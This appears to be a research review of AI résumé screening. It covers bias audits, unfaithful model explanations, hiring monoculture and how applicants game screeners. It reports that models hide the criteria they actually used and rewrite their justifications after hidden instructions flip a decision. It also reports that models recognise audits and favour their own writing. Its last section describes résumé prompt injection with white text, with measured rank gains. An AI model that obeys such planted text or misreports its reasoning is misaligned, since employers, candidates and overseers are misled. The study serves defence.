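Researchers call an explanation "unfaithful" when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Karvonen and Marks checked the written reasoning from their tests that showed bias, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, in reasoning mode, changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning never acknowledged the signal.

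A human reviewer who checks quoted excerpts, as Purdue's coordinator did, can confirm that the applicant wrote them but can't tell whether they determined the score.

Roy and colleagues found that explanations can also change to fit a decision. They tried to reverse models' decisions with unauthorized requests and with instructions hidden in résumés. In all 93 cases where the attempt worked, the model's justification gained a new error or contradiction. This happened in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision held. In one example, the model changed a candidate's requirements from "not met" to "met" and supplied new reasons, so anyone who read only the final record would have seen a qualified candidate.

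Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated tool, described in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, to find criteria that models use but don't mention. One model reads a sample of applications and suggests features that might affect decisions. The tool then writes versions of each application with and without the feature, and the model under test judges both. The tool reports a feature if it significantly changes decisions and the model under test cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flips.

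In hiring tests on seven models, the search found effects of about 3 to 5 points, mostly in favor of women and candidates with Black-sounding names. One model, QwQ-32B, favored Spanish speakers by 4 points for a job with no language requirement. Arcuschin and colleagues also checked the search by telling a model to secretly follow a particular bias, and the search caught 34 of 40 such biases.

Models' explanations included some of the features that changed their decisions, such as international experience and how near the candidate lived. Employers can therefore use these explanations to find criteria to investigate, but they can't assume that the explanations include every criterion.

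#### Removing a bias from inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers that represent the text as the model processes it. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. As the model read a résumé, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

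v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint. The formula removes the difference along u and leaves the rest of v unchanged.

This typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when a candidate's college was the only clue to race. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But the method requires access to a model's activations, which an employer using a commercial model through its developer's service doesn't normally have. Somebody must also know which attribute to remove. Karvonen and Marks worry that if race and gender bias returns this easily after developers have worked to reduce it, models probably have many other biases that have had less attention.

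### Higher salary estimates for men

In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues found an advantage for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each résumé's versions had the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

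Five models, most of them fairly old, estimated a salary for each version. Each model did this once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

Because the versions differed in several ways, Keita and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to separate the effects, with 300 résumés, four models and both roles. The words associated with men raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, even when the name and pronouns stayed the same. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in four of the eight, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the total gap. Much of the apparent gender gap therefore came from how candidates described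 themselves.

Instructions didn't reliably control what the models used. Telling them to consider only the name, while still showing them the whole profile, widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations. The role with fairness training narrowed it in some cases and widened it in others.

### An audit that found no demographic gap

*FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how 14 models allocate charitable aid, suggests that the form of the question can reverse a model's bias. The models favored minorities when they rated claimants one at a time but penalized some groups when they ranked claimants side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tests for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

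The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they used 12 applications under 40 names and asked for a rating out of five, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons of race and gender remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White candidates differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

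A gap may exist even where the study found no significant one. In hiring, Black candidates received ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, and this small advantage may be real. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their method by planting artificial biases in the triage rankings, and it reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. After collecting more hiring rankings, they could rule out a hiring penalty for Black candidates as large as the biggest ranking gap in the charity study, but they could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

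The order in which candidates were listed affected their ranking at least as much as any other factor measured. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues' models instead favored candidates listed later, so an employer can't assume which position has the advantage.

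An audit can find a bias that doesn't exist if it fails to hold everything else fixed. Vohra and Ravikiran made this mistake in one part of their study, where rewording the instructions seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 rating points for Black candidates. The Black names had ended up on weaker applications, and when the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording almost disappeared.

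### How the results can both hold

These audits tested different models and asked them different questions.

| Audit | Models | Prompt and question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | 2024–2025 | Company description; interview or not | Gaps up to about 12 points, favoring Black and female candidates |
| Keita and colleagues | Mostly older | Full profile; estimated salary | Estimates 1–2.8% higher for men |
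| Vohra and Ravikiran | Current in 2026 | Minimal prompt; rating, decision or ranking | No gap that survived correction |

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result fits what Karvonen and Marks found with simple prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran did not give the models a company description or an instruction to be highly selective, the details that had brought out the bias in the earlier work. Their test could reliably detect a difference of half a point in hiring decisions, so it was sensitive enough to find a bias as large as the one Karvonen and Marks reported. Their models were also newer, and Gao and colleagues' results show that bias can change between versions. Running the newer models with the fuller prompts would show whether the prompts or the models explain the null result.

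The salary gap is also compatible with the null result, because a model could estimate one candidate's salary 2% higher and still shortlist both. Keita and colleagues also changed descriptive words, while Vohra and Ravikiran changed only names.

Large name-based gaps therefore seem unlikely when a current model gets a short, plain prompt. Employers that use long prompts about their company and culture have much less reason to be confident of this.

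### When the model recognizes the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran's most transparent test showed models the same application under four names, and the models gave all four candidates the same rank every time. When the researchers later showed them the request and asked what it was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they always chose that answer when it was one of the options.

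The disguised test combined applications of different quality and spread the names evenly among them. The models called it a fairness test in only 2% of their own descriptions. When the researchers offered a list of answers, the figure rose to 70%, but the models also chose that answer for 74% of sets that contained no demographic comparison, so the list seems to have suggested it.

The ties in the transparent test are hard to interpret. A model might tie the candidates because it recognizes an audit or because their qualifications are identical. The models also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, but they usually described those sets as fairness tests too.

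A perfect result on a transparent audit provides little assurance. It shows that the model treats candidates equally when their résumés are obviously identical, but employers seldom receive identical résumés. *FairFund-Bench* found bias several times greater in disguised tests than in transparent ones, though the bias was small overall. Vohra and Ravikiran couldn't check whether this holds in hiring, because their transparent test produced only ties.

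An employer should therefore ask a vendor for results from disguised audits, or from audits that show the model one application at a time. In open-ended answers, models never described a single application as a fairness test, though they may have detected some tests without reporting them. Disguised audits need more data because differences in application quality add noise. Vohra and Ravikiran needed 750 sets of four to rule out the penalty in hiring rankings, after finding that 150 were too few.

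### What an employer of overseers would need to know

Most audits change the candidate's name because nearly everyone agrees that a name shouldn't affect the score. There is no such agreement about caution, dissent or an unusual background. A candidate who delayed a product release to recheck a result may have been careful or just slow. An audit can measure how the model responds to that delay, but the employer has to decide which response it wants.

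For an evaluator job, the employer could write two versions of one résumé paragraph, one in which the candidate reports an unwelcome result and argues for delaying a release, and one in which the candidate reports the expected result and supports the release. The versions should be equally long and show the same technical skill, and experienced evaluators should confirm that they are equally strong. The employer would then give the model both versions with the prompt used in real screening, including the job description and any text about the company, and repeat this with many résumés. It should look at junior and senior candidates separately, in case the model rewards dissent in one group and penalizes it in the other.

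If the model gives different decisions for the two applications in one pair out of ten, about 300 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points. Detecting a gap like GPT-3.5's 2.1 points would take about 1,000 pairs. At Purdue's cost of two cents a statement, reading those 2,000 applications would cost $40. Writing good pairs is harder. Arcuschin and colleagues' quality check discarded 42% of the features their tool proposed, because the edited versions might also have changed something else.

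A preference too small to detect reliably can still affect who gets through. Vohra and Ravikiran's original hiring rankings could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. Suppose half the applicants are dissenters and a model marks them down by that much. If scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, dissenters will make up only about 40% of the top tenth.

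The existing audits offer some clues about how models treat unusual backgrounds. Gemini's large penalty for freelancers with no platform history suggests that a model may penalize newcomers, and the college tests show that a single affiliation can change a decision. Karvonen and Marks, Keita and colleagues and the others didn't test dissent. Candidates with words like "decisive" got higher salaries, so "careful" might do worse, but nobody has compared the two. Mao and colleagues tested attitudes to AI, which are closer to what oversight employers need to know.

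Current methods could answer many of these questions, but only if someone thinks to ask them. An automated search uses a language model to suggest what to test, and that model may miss the same qualities that the screener misses. Arcuschin and colleagues' tool also accepts suggestions from people. Experienced evaluators and red-teamers would be good people to ask, especially those the employer hired without using the screener.

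## Whether the same people are rejected everywhere

If employers use the same model to screen candidates, a hidden preference in it may keep a candidate out of every job in the field, rather than just one. Researchers call it "systemic rejection" when an applicant is turned down for every position they apply for. Sharing an algorithm in this way, known as algorithmic monoculture, may also harm employers, because they can end up with worse hires even when the algorithm is better than the recruiters it replaces.

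### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* with a simple model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both firms. The recruiters make their mistakes independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

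Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a recruiter and by 0.46 for the algorithm.

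| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it, and each ends up with 61.8 instead of the 62.1 it would have had if both had used recruiters.

When both firms use the same algorithm, the firm that hires second does worse than it would with recruiters. Its average drops from 52.7 to 50, while the average for the firm that hires first rises from 71.4 to 73.6. The second firm has to take the second name on the list because the first firm has already hired the top one. Its own recruiter would have ranked the candidates separately, with another chance to notice a good candidate who was placed too low on the first list.

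The general proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. A firm that hires second must also do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking, which leaves more good candidates available.

If an algorithm starts out as accurate as a recruiter and slowly improves, at some point a firm whose rival uses the algorithm will do equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. Either way, it does worse than if both firms used recruiters, because a rival with the algorithm takes better candidates. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, both firms strictly prefer it but are still worse off than if both used recruiters.

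The loss is usually small in the examples researchers have worked out. In the three-candidate example, it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. With a better algorithm, both firms gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which the average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and in some cases with 15 candidates it can help.

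Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best they could have achieved. This holds for any number of firms and algorithms. They describe the result as reassuring, though a loss of up to half would still be large.

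The proof assumes that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one first as the worse one. A model that marks down people who question AI could break this assumption for a job in which questioning AI is a strength. The loss is unbounded if there is no limit on how wrong rankings can be in this way.

### Larger job markets

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models markets with many firms and applicants. Each firm scores applicants at their true value plus a random error and makes offers to those who score above a cutoff. Applicants accept the offer they like best. If firms assess applicants separately, an applicant has a different score at each firm and needs only one score above the cutoff to get an offer. If firms share an algorithm, the applicant has the same score everywhere.

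When there are many firms, employers do much better if each firm assesses applicants separately than if they all share one score. With separate assessments, every applicant gets a lucky score somewhere, and as long as extreme errors are rare enough, everyone's best score contains about the same amount of luck. Applicants' best scores then differ mainly because of their true value, so the market hires almost exactly the best people, even though no single firm can identify them. When all firms share one score, adding more firms doesn't correct its errors.

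Monoculture has some advantages for applicants. Firms in this model always fill their posts, so monoculture doesn't change the number of people without a job, although it makes strong applicants more likely to be among them. Everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, because a score that clears one firm's cutoff clears them all. Sending more applications brings no benefit, which helps people who can't send many.

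These advantages may not apply in AI safety, where some employers would rather leave a post empty than hire someone below their standard. If employers hire to a fixed standard instead of filling a fixed number of posts, a shared score leaves more people with no offer, because each applicant has one chance to meet the standard rather than several. Peng and Garg also point out that their results don't cover biases that monoculture spreads from one employer to many.

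### Four million applications through one vendor

The best data on real applicants come from Bommasani and colleagues, who studied the vendor pymetrics. Its software scored applicants on short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. The software was not a language model and did not read résumés. For each position, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from people chosen at random from its database. The company kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them when the person applied for another job.

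The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The software did not recommend about 42% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because positions attracted 2,400 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at those the software did not recommend. They did not see the employers' final decisions.

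Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got none, compared with the roughly 0.1% or less expected from independent decisions. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people. The result for four positions is much firmer because it covers almost 36,000 people.

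Some of the overlap arose because the vendor used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so anyone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score twice. But few people applied to two such employers. Most of the excess came from different models that gave similar weight to the same game results.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. Among invented applicants with ten applications, 3.2% got no responses, close to the 4% in the pymetrics data. But these companies responded to only about a quarter of applications, while pymetrics recommended more than half, so a much smaller share of its applicants should have been rejected everywhere.

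This comparison probably makes monoculture look worse than it is. Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which gave the companies little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and accurate screeners would tend to reject the same weak ones even if they shared no errors. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say how much of the excess was unfair. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that the study contains no causal evidence.

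The researchers also simulated what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They scored 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of the vendor's models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Real people don't apply for everything, so the researchers then limited each person to positions that shared applicants with the ones that person had applied for, which left an average of 145 models per person. Applicants needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

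The study also found racial disparities that did not appear in the vendor's overall averages. US regulators look for "adverse impact", which means that a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants.

### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

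Employers could try to avoid monoculture by using different language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different errors. They gave 71 models a set of multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

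In a hiring experiment, 20 models scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and the researchers scored a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They treated the difference between a model's score and the human score as the model's error. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was only slightly higher for models from the same company. These figures probably overstate how much the models' mistakes overlap, because when a human score is wrong, every model that scored the résumé correctly appears to have made the same error.

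Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had picked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have had none, because every firm would have interviewed the same people. Using different models therefore helped a lot, but the firms' choices were still far from independent. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job.

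In another simulation, each firm had one post to fill. Firms got the best hires when they used recent models from different companies. A random selection of models was more varied but led to worse hires, so accuracy mattered more than variety. Of the options that used language models, the worst for employers was for every firm to use the same randomly chosen model.

A single shared model gave successful applicants jobs they liked better, as Peng and Garg had predicted. It also made extra applications less useful. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

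These models date from 2024 or earlier. If the link between accuracy and similarity still holds, current models make fewer mistakes but share more of them.

### Which candidates language models exclude

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied who is disadvantaged when models agree. They tested the base and finished versions of ten open-weight models, each from a different developer. The base versions had been trained only to predict text, while the finished versions had also gone through post-training to make them usable assistants.

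Each prompt described a vacancy and two invented candidates, giving each candidate's job title, degree, school and skills. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. Each of the ten models chose between the two candidates 20 times, with each candidate listed first in half the trials. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the models chose them less than half the time.

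The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and the finished models 17.3%. Ten models would exclude about 0.2% if they chose by tossing a coin, and up to about half if they always agreed. Most of the increase seems to come from better judgment of qualifications. How well a candidate matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the finished models' choices, up from 9.3% for the base models.

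But the finished models also shared a bias against older candidates. They excluded 20.1% of candidates over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. All ten finished models favored younger candidates, by 1 to 13 percentage points, and in eight of them this bias was larger than in the base version. The shifts in race and gender bias were less consistent.

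The 17.3% comes from a test in which each candidate faced a single competitor, so it doesn't mean that language models would shut out one job seeker in six, and losing to a better candidate isn't unfair. The figure also depends heavily on the question. When the researchers asked the models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, the finished models excluded 47% to 55% of candidates, depending on the group, while the base models excluded less than 1%. Older candidates did worse in both tests. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

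A shared penalty for an early graduation date could be especially harmful in AI safety, where experienced people are the hardest to find. But the field is new, and some of its senior researchers may be too young for the penalty to affect them.

### Rejection across employers and uniformity within teams

These studies all follow applicants from one employer to another. Who ends up on the same team matters more for oversight, because even a large team will miss a flaw if all its members have the same blind spot for it.

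A market can have one problem without the other. Suppose again that half of the qualified applicants verify what an AI system tells them and half take it on trust, and that ten employers each hire five people. In one version, every employer uses a screener that makes each hire 70% likely to be a trusting person. Verifiers are then at a disadvantage with every employer, and about 17% of teams have no verifiers.

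In another version, five employers use a screener that makes each hire 90% likely to be trusting, and the other five use one that makes each hire 90% likely to be a verifier. Neither type of candidate is at a disadvantage in the market as a whole, but about 30% of teams have no verifier. An audit that checked only for systemic rejection would rate this market as better, even though more of its teams lack a verifier.

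Variety between employers still helps when several organizations check the same AI system. If one team of each kind tests it, at least one team will almost certainly include a verifier. The same applies to human raters. Developers pool their judgments in training, so it is the variety of the whole pool that matters, across all the recruitment companies that supply raters.

None of these studies measured how similar team members were to one another, so they provide only indirect evidence about teams. A classifier that selects people who resemble current staff, like pymetrics's, seems likely to make teams more uniform, but Bommasani and colleagues had no data on whom the employers eventually hired.

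Kleinberg and Raghavan's model suggests a way to hire for a team. A committee filling two posts can rank the candidates once and take the top two, or it can hire the first person and then rank the rest again from scratch. Under the first of their two conditions, re-ranking leads to a better second hire. In the three-candidate example, it raises the average value of the second hire from 50 to 52.7.

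This is a gain in quality, and the model does not measure variety. But a fresh ranking also gives a second chance to candidates whose strengths the first one overlooked, which should make the team more varied. Running the same language model again would probably repeat most of its mistakes, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a different language model would repeat many of them. A work test or a careful human reader is more likely to give an independent assessment.

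### What a shared screener would do in AI safety

AI safety is small enough for one screening model to affect the whole field. The June 2026 count included 69 open roles at eight organizations, and many people probably apply to several of them.

Suppose a strong candidate applies to five organizations. The table shows the chance that all five screens reject this person. The middle column assumes that the five scores follow bell curves and have the correlation of 0.65 that Kim and colleagues found between different models' errors.

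| Strong candidates each screen passes | Independent screens | Different language models | One shared model and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 3% | 22% | 50% |

If 60 strong candidates apply to five organizations and each screen passes 90% of them, a shared screener leads all five organizations to reject the same six people. With different models, all five reject only about one. If each screen passes only half, a shared screener leads all five to reject 30 people, and different models lead them all to reject about 13. Using different models therefore protects candidates much less when employers reject a large share of them.

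Losing six of the 60 may do a single employer little harm, and the employer can't see that its competitors have rejected the same six. The harm to the field is greater if those six have something in common, such as training in another discipline or a habit of challenging accepted results.

The pymetrics applicants could largely escape systemic rejection by sending 25 applications. A newcomer to AI safety can't do that, because only about four of the 69 open roles were accessible to people early in their careers. Fellowships add chances, but there are few fellowships too.

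Organizations that use different models or human readers could still reject the same people if they share a rubric. Their mistakes in reading an application would vary, but any mistake in the rubric would affect them all. For example, if other organizations copied MATS's practice of giving lower research grades for experience in distant fields, a physicist with unusual skills could lose points everywhere, however carefully each organization read the application.

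A version of monoculture already exists inside MATS, where in 2026 one low score at the central, model-graded stage could rule out an applicant before several mentors had the chance to judge them separately. A rejection may also hurt the applicant later, because mentors favored people with references from AI safety organizations, and fellowships are one way to get those references.

A shared screener would also make employers compete for the same people. If eight organizations rank the same ten people at the top, those ten will get several offers each. The organizations they turn down will have to go further down the list or leave posts empty. This is the advantage for applicants that Peng and Garg describe, but only those at the top of the list get it.

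Small AI safety organizations hire through overlapping networks, so they may well reject many of the same applicants already. A shared model would increase systemic rejection only if it made their decisions more alike than they are now.

The organizations could measure this by combining their pass-or-fail decisions, with applicants' consent, and checking whether more people fail everywhere than they would expect from their separate rejection rates. They would also need to have someone reread a sample of the applications that failed everywhere, because those applicants may simply be unsuited to the work.

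## How candidates game model screeners

When several employers use the same screening model, the same trick works on all of them. Applicants have good reason to look for one, especially in a field with few openings. Some ask a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph, some hide instructions to the screening model in their résumé, and a few have another person or an AI take the test or interview for them. The employer learns less about the applicant as the deception increases.

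Adapting to a screen isn't always a problem. Someone who practices reading agent transcripts to pass a transcript test will probably become a better evaluator. A screen also stays useful if strong candidates can pass it more easily than weak ones, which is how the economist Michael Spence explained the value of costly signals in 1973. It stops being useful when everyone can pass it with equally little effort.

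Suppose half of the applicants for a job are strong, and 60% of the strong applicants but only 20% of the weak ones write a letter tailored to it. Then 75% of the tailored letters come from strong applicants. If chatbots enable 90% of each group to write one, that share falls to 50%, the same as in the whole applicant pool, so whether an applicant sent one no longer helps the employer identify strong applicants.

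### Polished writing

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal engaged with the job advertisement, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on the application. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. An increase of one standard deviation in tailoring improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as a price cut of $25.67, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half on an application.

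In April 2023, Freelancer.com added a tool that writes workers' proposals. By the spring of 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring was worth only $14.85, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, and they tended to score lower the longer workers spent on them. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers can't see it.

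Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In their simulated economic model, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The employers lose little, because wages fall by 5%, which makes up for the weaker workers. A safety team could not make up for a weak evaluator by paying a lower salary.

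*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a companion study of the same platform, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool's launch, and by more among experienced employers. Employers instead paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, which summarize past work on the platform. The study found no change in total hiring or job completion, at least in the first few months. But this shift favors people who already have a good reputation. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent to a reputation score is a reference from someone in the field.

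An application written with AI can still show effort. Most workers submitted the tool's draft with little or no change, but the same worker was more likely to win a job after spending longer editing the draft. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Some of this may be because workers took more care over jobs that already suited them.

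Employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored proposals within months, but a model with a fixed rubric will keep scoring them highly until somebody changes the prompt. Purdue's rubric included whether students had competed for opportunities. Factual criteria like this should be harder to game, because better descriptions from a chatbot don't give applicants achievements they lack, though applicants can still invent them.

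### Choosing the employer's model

If a screening model rates its own writing above equally good text from others, an applicant can gain an advantage by finding out which model the employer uses and writing the application with it.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested nine models on 2,245 real résumés written before language models were widely used. Each model read a résumé without its opening summary, wrote a new summary, and then chose between its own version and the original. Eight of the nine preferred their own. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing, the larger models still favored their own text by 67 to 82 percentage points. (The two-page version published in October 2025 gives 68% to 92%.) These figures are gaps between two selection rates, so a gap of 82 points means that the model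 chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

Better writing doesn't seem to fully explain the models' preference for their own summaries. People judged some of the pairs without knowing who wrote each summary, and all three models in that comparison consistently chose their own even where people preferred the original. The bias was usually smaller when the models only polished the applicant's own summary, which is probably how most people use them, but for some models it still exceeded 90 points.

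Critics can fairly object that nobody hires from a summary alone. In the paper, the models rewrote only the summary, and they chose between the two versions without seeing a job description or work history. Both versions described the same person, so the models had little but style to judge by. The 67 to 82 points are therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but a poor estimate of its effect in a real screen, where candidates differ in more important ways.

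Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, who appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with the model's, so the paired entries were again identical apart from the summary. The model picked four of the ten entries. Entries with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If 60% is a ratio, the model's versions took about 2.5 of the four places, compared with two without bias. The paper elsewhere uses "more likely" for a gap in selection rates, and if it does so here, the effect is larger.

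#### When every applicant uses AI

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, test a setup closer to a real screen. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. The evaluators saw the CV alone, the letter alone or both.

Evaluators that saw only the letter gave the most popular writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.45 points more than average and the least popular, Llama-3.1-8B, 0.53 points less. When they could also see the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Self-preference was then at most 0.22 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. For comparison, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones on their CVs alone. The objection to the earlier experiment therefore seems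 largely right, because which model wrote the letter affects the score much less when the evaluator can also see the CV.

Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst pairing, the 25 stronger candidates for a job all used Llama-3.1-8B and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. This mismatch pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top half. For some evaluators, the worst mismatch pushed out as many as 3.2. Ordinary noise had as large an effect as the 1.8 figure, since adding the letters pushed out about two of the 25 even when everybody used the same writing model.

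In a real applicant pool, the stronger candidates would rarely all use the worst tool. The two least popular writers were small models that run on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues chose them to represent people without a paid subscription, but many such people would presumably use the free version of a commercial chatbot instead. The candidates also hadn't applied for these jobs, because the researchers matched real CVs to real advertisements themselves.

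All nine evaluators rewarded letters that resembled the job advertisement, nearly three times as strongly as any other feature of the writing. This may be partly justified, since a well-matched candidate's letter should resemble the advertisement more. But this resemblance stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com. Measurable features such as this one accounted for almost all of the effect of which model wrote the letter, so applicants have more to gain from using a good model and staying close to the advertisement than from guessing which model the employer uses.

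If a chatbot wrote an application, the style reveals little about how the applicant thinks. This slightly weakens the worry that a screener will pick reviewers who share its preference for fluent, confident writing. The screener may instead be selecting people who are comfortable letting a model write for them.

#### Reducing self-preference

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61 and LLaMA 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced the gaps to 30 and 23. Two coin tosses in place of the small models would have halved the gaps, so the vote's results are less impressive than they look. The researchers didn't test whether the vote made the screen worse at recognizing good candidates, as coin tosses would.

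When the evaluator models saw the CV as well as the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least affected by which model the applicant used, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the most affected. The order was quite different when they saw only the letters, so an employer choosing an evaluator should test it on the documents it will receive.

### Hidden instructions

In prompt injection, an applicant adds text meant to instruct the screening model rather than inform it. Some applicants hide this text from human readers, for instance by using white letters on a white page.

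Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. They added one sentence to a résumé without adding any qualifications. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model how to rank them. They tested an equal pool, in which every candidate had five years of experience, and a mixed pool, in which half had ten years and half had five.

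The table shows the average number of places gained when one candidate tried this. The figure in brackets is the share of trials in which the candidate moved up.

| Candidate | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Mixed pool, more experienced | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
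| Mixed pool, less experienced | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

One of Baxi and colleagues' results is worse than their conclusion that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an instruction moved less experienced candidates up by 6.5 places on average. The lowest possible starting place was tenth, so they must have finished at 3.5 or better on average, among candidates with twice their experience.

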